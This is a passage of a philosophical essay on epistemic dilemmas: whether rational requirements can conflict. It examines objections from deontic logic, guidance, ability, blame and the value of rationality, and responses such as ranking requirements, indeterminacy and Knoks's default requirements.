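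### The logic of "ought"

Standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of "ought" and "may", rules out conflicts altogether, including those with a best option. It contains these principles:

- *Agglomeration*: if you ought to do A and you ought to do B, you ought to do both.
- *Ought entailment*: if doing A logically entails doing B, and you ought to do A, you ought to do B.
- *Ought implies can*: if you ought to do A, you can do A.

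Suppose that you ought to believe p and also ought not to. It follows that you ought to do everything:

1. You ought to believe p.
2. You ought not to believe p.
3. By agglomeration, you ought both to believe p and not to believe p.
4. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so both believing p and not believing p entails, for example, eating your hat.
5. By ought entailment, you ought to eat your hat.

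It also follows that you ought to do the impossible, which contradicts the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. You ought to believe p.
2. You ought not to believe p.
3. By agglomeration, you ought both to believe p and not to believe p.
4. Nobody can do both.
5. Since "ought" implies "can", it is not the case that you ought to do both, which contradicts line 3.

Hughes blocks both arguments by rejecting agglomeration, as Bernard Williams and other moral philosophers did before him. But people rely on the principle all the time. If you ought to bring your passport and ought to bring your ticket, it seems to follow that you ought to bring both. *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* objects that anyone who rejects agglomeration must either leave such reasoning unexplained or restrict the principle, which makes the theory more complicated. But the restriction could be simple. Agglomeration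 might hold whenever a person can do both things, which covers the passport and the ticket but not the dilemma.

Hughes also argues that the preface paradox gives us an independent reason to reject agglomeration, but this argument is weak. He says that since the author ought to believe each of her 300 claims, agglomeration implies that she ought to believe that they are all true, which seems wrong. In fact, agglomeration implies only that she ought to hold all 300 beliefs. To conclude that she ought also to believe their conjunction, we need the closure requirement, which Worsnip had good reasons for rejecting.

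Lou Goble keeps agglomeration but restricts the principle that if you ought to do A, and doing A entails doing B, then you ought to do B. Goble applies it only when you are permitted to do A. Nobody is permitted both to believe p and not to believe it, so a conflict between those two demands no longer implies that you ought to do something unrelated, such as eat your hat. The restriction doesn't answer the argument from "ought implies can", so Goble's solution also requires giving up that principle, at least for conflicts.

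A shorter argument uses the principle that if you ought to do something, you may do it. If you ought to believe p, then you may believe p, so it can't also be true that you ought not to believe p. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this principle is so close to the claim that there are no dilemmas that it can't be used to prove that claim. The same is true of the principle that if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you can do both. It rules out conflicts without relying on agglomeration, but nobody who accepts conflicts has a reason to accept it.

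Ralph Wedgwood avoids these arguments by defining a dilemma without using "ought". According to Hughes's summary, he thinks a person is in a dilemma when different values rank the available responses differently, so that every response is in some way worse than some alternative. This doesn't even appear contradictory, since a small flat near work can be better for commuting than a large one far away, but worse for space. The logical objections therefore show that someone who accepts conflicting oughts must revise the standard logic, but not that a thinker always has a faultless option.

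### Guidance

Hughes argues in *Epistemology Without Guidance* that usefulness as advice gives us no reason to prefer one epistemic theory to another, even though a theory that tells people both to believe p and not to believe it seems useless. Any standard for useful guidance is either so high that no plausible theory meets it or so low that even theories with dilemmas do. Evidentialism fails the high standard, since it gives no usable advice to the juror who can't tell what his evidence supports. Under a low standard, the thieves have usable advice even though they will break the truth norm, because they can try to follow both that norm and the evidential requirement by believing what their evidence indicates is true.

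Hughes also suggests that a theory of epistemic norms may not need to give guidance. The requirement to believe only what one knows arguably applies to a leopard, although a leopard can't consult it. Christensen similarly distinguishes a manual for improving one's thinking from a theory of what rationality is. He adds that when requirements conflict but one option is best, a theory can still give guidance by recommending that option.

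The objection is therefore strongest against a strict dilemma that a person can recognise. The preface writer is in one if Worsnip's two requirements both apply to her, and no theory that includes both can determine which she should break. A theory that leaves this unresolved may still be more accurate than one that gives a definite but arbitrary answer.

Some people object that the thieves can't be in a dilemma because they can't know that they are in one. Littlejohn observes that this objection would make dilemmas *luminous*, Williamson's term for conditions that a person can always know they are in when they are in them. Williamson has argued that hardly any conditions are luminous. A person can have a fever or a badly supported belief without being in a position to know it, and it is hard to see why a dilemma should be different.

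### Ability

The best argument that you are required to believe something only if you can believe it starts from an argument that Peter Graham discusses in ethics. You have no duty to end all suffering by snapping your fingers, but you would if you could. The obvious explanation is that duties depend on ability. In Hughes's parallel for belief, you are not required to believe every logical consequence of what you know, but you would be if they were all as obvious to you as 1 + 1 = 2.

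Other examples suggest that rationality can demand more than a person can do. Hughes imagines someone so paranoid that he can't help seeing signs of a conspiracy everywhere. His beliefs are still irrational, even though he can't do any better. Christensen describes a person who tells her psychiatrist that she has no evidence that she is worthless but can't stop believing it. *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* argues instead that people ought to revise their beliefs in response to counter-evidence and must therefore be able to. If so, the patient's conviction is not a belief. It seems more natural to say that she has an irrational belief she can't get rid of.

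*Inability and Obligation in Intellectual Evaluation* (Buckwalter and Turri 2018) reports four experiments in which participants attributed responsibilities to believe things even to people who were unable to believe them. Participants also sometimes held people responsible for failing to form true beliefs on good evidence, whether or not the consequences were serious. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the concept of an intellectual responsibility does not entail ability.

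Buckwalter and Turri's earlier paper on moral duties, *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), reported eight experiments with a similar result. In one of the cases, described in the University of Waterloo's *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability*, two swimmers are drowning too far apart for a lifeguard to save both. This is closer to a dilemma than a simple case of inability, because the lifeguard could save either swimmer. But *Does ought imply can?* (Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, 2017) criticised the design of the moral experiments and found, with an improved design, that people do make obligation depend on ability. One difficulty is that somebody who says a man is obliged to return a book he has since lost may mean only that he was obliged to return it before he lost it.

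These results are evidence about the ordinary concept of obligation, and they make it harder to treat "ought implies can" as a truism. They don't settle whether anyone can be under two incompatible demands. A defender of dilemmas can also accept that "ought" implies "can". The thieves are able to believe that they have a Brueghel and able not to believe it, so they can meet each demand separately. They face a demand that nobody could meet only if agglomeration combines the two into one.

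### Trust and blame

Moral philosophers often recognise a dilemma by what it leaves behind. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting fascism with the Free French and staying with his mother, who depended on him. He would have had reason to feel guilty whichever he chose. Daniel Greco doubts that beliefs can leave anything comparable. The thieves need not apologise to anyone for believing that they have a Brueghel. Greco suggests that epistemic blame consists instead in ceasing to trust a person as a source of information, and argues that this can never be unavoidable. Hughes presents the argument as follows:

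1. Today you trust Dylan, and you believe on her word that vitamin C prevents colds.
2. You know that tomorrow she will face a dilemma, so you will blame her whatever she believes.
3. You therefore know that tomorrow you will stop trusting her, and will no longer think you have enough evidence about vitamin C.
4. She has done nothing wrong yet, so today you still trust her and believe what she told you.
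5. But your beliefs today should reflect what you expect to believe tomorrow (a principle called *Reflection*).
6. So unavoidable blame would make you violate Reflection, and there can be no epistemic dilemmas.

Hughes rejects the fourth step. It may be unfair to punish people for what they haven't yet done, but withdrawing trust is not a punishment. If you know that Dylan is about to watch a programme full of conspiracy theories and will believe all of it, you can sensibly stop relying on her now. Hughes also points out that the argument proves too much. It would work equally well if Dylan were going to believe something tomorrow without evidence, so it would also show that there is no norm against believing without evidence. These replies are decisive against the argument from Reflection.

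A simpler objection still applies. Most of the supposed dilemmas involve no loss of trust. Nobody would trust the thieves less for being fooled by a perfect replica, or trust Aisha less for heeding a warning about hypoxia. Hughes responds that unavoidable blame isn't what makes a case an epistemic dilemma. He argues that norms also apply to octopuses, which need accurate beliefs about their surroundings, even though we never trusted them as informants.

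Michael Deigan suggests a different sign, puzzlement, which is the state of having ruled out every answer one can think of. Children under four usually lack the concept of a false belief, so they can't make sense of a girl who looks for a toy where she left it after someone else has moved it. Deigan thinks that a puzzled person has broken an epistemic requirement, and that these children can't avoid puzzlement. But the thieves aren't puzzled, and neither is Aisha in this sense, so his test picks out different cases. The absence of guilt, mistrust or puzzlement is weak evidence that a person has met every requirement. As Hughes says, a belief about ancient Egypt can be badly supported even if nobody worries about it.

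### The value of being rational

Smithies argues that dilemmas would deprive rationality of its value. Being epistemically rational always has some value, and it means meeting all of rationality's requirements. If those requirements conflicted, meeting them all would be logically impossible, and a logically impossible situation has no value. Smithies concludes that the requirements never conflict.

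Christensen replies that rationality comes in degrees, as efficiency does in cars. A more efficient car is better than a less efficient one, even though perfect efficiency is impossible. Hughes doubts that this answers Smithies, who can accept that more rationality is better than less. Hughes instead questions whether impossible situations lack value. For example, a drug might make you happy but damage your health. You can't both take it and not take it, but if you could, you would have both happiness and health, which seems better than having only one.

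Christensen's reply is better than Hughes allows. The claim that rationality is always valuable is plausible if it means that being more rational is always better in some way than being less rational. Smithies needs the stronger claim that *perfect* rationality is valuable in every situation, and so is always possible. Someone who accepts dilemmas can deny the stronger claim and still explain why Aisha should heed the warning.

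### Whether anyone has a duty to believe

If Nelson is right that we have no positive epistemic duties, many conflicts would disappear, because the thieves and Aisha could avoid breaking any requirement by taking no attitude.

Hughes offers three replies. Rationality might require people to believe only what is especially obvious, but it is hard to say what counts as obvious, and there may still be too many obvious things to believe. It might require only dispositional beliefs, the kind that people have without thinking about them. You had probably never considered whether Angela Merkel's father was over five metres tall, but you already believed that he wasn't. Or it might require people to believe what their evidence supports, but only on questions that interest them.

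The last reply is the best, because it explains why nobody has to form endless beliefs about a city street and why the thieves can't ignore their question. The bridging premise needs a similar limit anyway. Buckwalter and Turri found that people hold others responsible for failing to form well-supported true beliefs, which is some evidence that such duties are part of ordinary thinking. Nelson's argument is therefore a good reason to limit duties to believe, but not to abandon them.

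### Ranking the requirements or separating them

Even if none of these objections is conclusive, a theorist may want to make conflicts less severe. One way is to rank the requirements, as Christensen does when he says that Aisha should heed the warning. This leaves a conflict but no strict dilemma. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* goes further in the case of the runner who will lose if she believes that she will win. On Simion's view, the runner's knowledge of this effect undercuts her evidence that she will win, so the evidence no longer gives her a reason to believe it. But that evidence seems to be undercut only if she forms the belief. If she doesn't, it is as strong as ever.

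Smithies raises a problem for ranking evidence against coherence. Sartre's student can weigh his mother's needs against his country's because both give him reasons to act. If coherence also gives people reasons for belief, then not all reasons for belief are evidence, and a central idea of evidentialism is false. If it doesn't, it is unclear what we would be weighing against the evidence. This is a difficulty for evidentialists who want to rank the two, but other theorists don't claim that all reasons for belief are evidence.

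Another response is to separate senses of "ought", as Littlejohn does for the thieves and Worsnip did in 2018 for Mabel. We then don't need to revise deontic logic, but we can no longer ask which demand matters more. Smithies objects that this question makes sense, and has a clear answer, when a pilot is warned about hypoxia.

In Worsnip's version, rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together. Christensen also objects that someone who believes that giant lizards run the world, and believes that the evidence supports this, may then count as perfectly rational. He adds that a thinker like Aisha still can't satisfy both standards.

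### Indeterminacy

Leonard says of other conflicts, as he does of Aisha's, that it is indeterminate what the person ought to believe. On his view, a person determinately ought to do something only if every largest set of principles that can be satisfied together requires it, so it is never determinately true that she ought to do the impossible.

Smithies objects that this makes too much indeterminate, including whether a pilot should ignore strong evidence of hypoxia. Christensen adds that whether a credence is definitely irrational depends on how we count principles, which it shouldn't. The laws of probability can be stated as one principle or as three, and a principle about trusting experts might conflict with the laws taken together but not with every one of them. In that case, none of the laws apply if they count as one principle, but some still apply if they count as three.

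### Requirements that hold by default

Knoks treats requirements as defaults, which a person should meet unless others get in the way. His main example is a case in which Sherlock Holmes correctly concludes that a maid committed a murder. Holmes then learns that Professor Moriarty has put a drug in his tea that distorts the judgement of 95 per cent of detectives without their noticing. Holmes is in fact immune. Let M be the proposition that the maid did it, and N the proposition that his evidence does not support believing M. If his evidence supports both, there are three default requirements:

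- *First-order*: believe M.
- *Higher-order*: believe N.
- *Enkratic*: if you believe N, don't believe M.

In standard deontic logic, the last two imply that Holmes ought not to believe M, which contradicts the first. Knoks's rule avoids this result:

1. Find every largest set of default requirements that Holmes can meet together. Here, any two can be met together but not all three.
2. Work out what he would do in meeting each set. He would believe both M and N, or M but not N, or N but not M.
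3. He ought to do only what all these sets have in common.

The sets have in common only that Holmes believes at least one of M and N. So he ought to believe at least one of them, but it is not true that he ought to believe M, or that he ought not to believe it. Any of the three responses is fully rational, although each leaves one default unmet.

This is too permissive for anyone who thinks that Holmes should not believe both M and N. Knoks therefore lets some defaults outweigh others. A default drops out if weightier ones can be met together and rule out meeting it. Applied to Holmes, this gives a different answer depending on which default has the least weight:

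| Default with the least weight | What Holmes ought to do |
|---|---|
| First-order | Believe N but not M |
| Higher-order | Believe M but not N |
| Enkratic | Believe both M and N |

Knoks thinks the weights depend on details the story omits. If a security camera had filmed someone who looked just like the maid committing the murder, and the drug was known to affect only complicated reasoning, he would not call Holmes irrational for believing the maid did it.

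The problem of counting principles affects this rule too, at least before we add weights. Suppose we combine the first-order and higher-order defaults into one, "believe M and N". Holmes can then meet either this default or the enkratic one, but not both. The enkratic default rules out only believing M and N together, so the two defaults share no requirement, and Holmes may now believe neither proposition. He had to believe at least one of them when we counted the same demands separately.

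In *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, Knoks compares two ways of avoiding dilemmas between rules such as "believe what you perceive" and "believe outstanding testimony". The first builds exceptions into each rule with an "unless" clause. The second treats each rule as contributing to an overall verdict, much as a default does. Both make Worsnip's warning more pressing, since a philosopher can defend almost any rule by adding an exception or adjusting a weight. A theory is testable only if its defenders state in advance what the exceptions or weights depend on.

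Default requirements are still the most promising of these approaches, because they explain how a demand can be genuine without always prevailing. They also make the difference between accepting and rejecting dilemmas smaller than it looks. Knoks calls Holmes fully rational if he gives the best available response, while Christensen would say that even this response is flawed. Both agree that Holmes falls short of something that good thinkers normally achieve.

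### When a conflict favours one theory over another

Since conflicts between demands may be real, a theory is not refuted just because it leads to one. A case favours a rival only if the rival avoids the conflict without creating an equally serious problem elsewhere. On Smithies's view, for example, evidence never supports akratic pairs, but ideal thinkers must be certain of every logical truth and of exactly what their evidence supports. Anyone who finds this requirement less plausible than the conflict in Mabel's case has no reason to prefer his view.

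A debate about practical reasons shows how dilemmas can fail as a test of a theory. Strict evidentialists hold that only evidence provides reasons for belief, while pragmatists hold that practical benefits can too. Suppose you can see that no tree is growing out of your office floor, but somebody offers you $100,000 to suspend judgement about it. Evidentialism implies that you ought epistemically to believe that there is no tree, although you would be better off suspending judgement. Matthew McGrath and Juan Comesaña think the best argument against strict evidentialism is based on conflicts like this. According to Hughes, they accept that strict evidentialism leads to such dilemmas but argue that pragmatism does too. If they are right, these dilemmas are no reason to become a pragmatist.

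The bridging premise, that a person ought to hold the attitudes that are justified for her, must also not be the only source of the difference between the theories. Evidentialists and reliabilists agree that the thieves' belief is justified, so if only the evidentialist faces a conflict, that is because only she accepts the premise. The conflict then counts, if at all, against the premise and not against her account of justification. For a fair comparison, we should apply the premise to both theories or to neither, in which case the thieves' conflict arises for both or for neither.

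The case of Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that his childhood memories are wrong, is a better test. If we apply the bridging premise to both theories, simple reliabilism implies that he ought to keep believing his memories, which conflicts with the demand to take his parents' word seriously. Evidentialism implies that he ought to suspend judgement, as that demand requires. Because the theories differ on which attitude is justified, the conflict counts against simple reliabilism and not just against the bridging premise.
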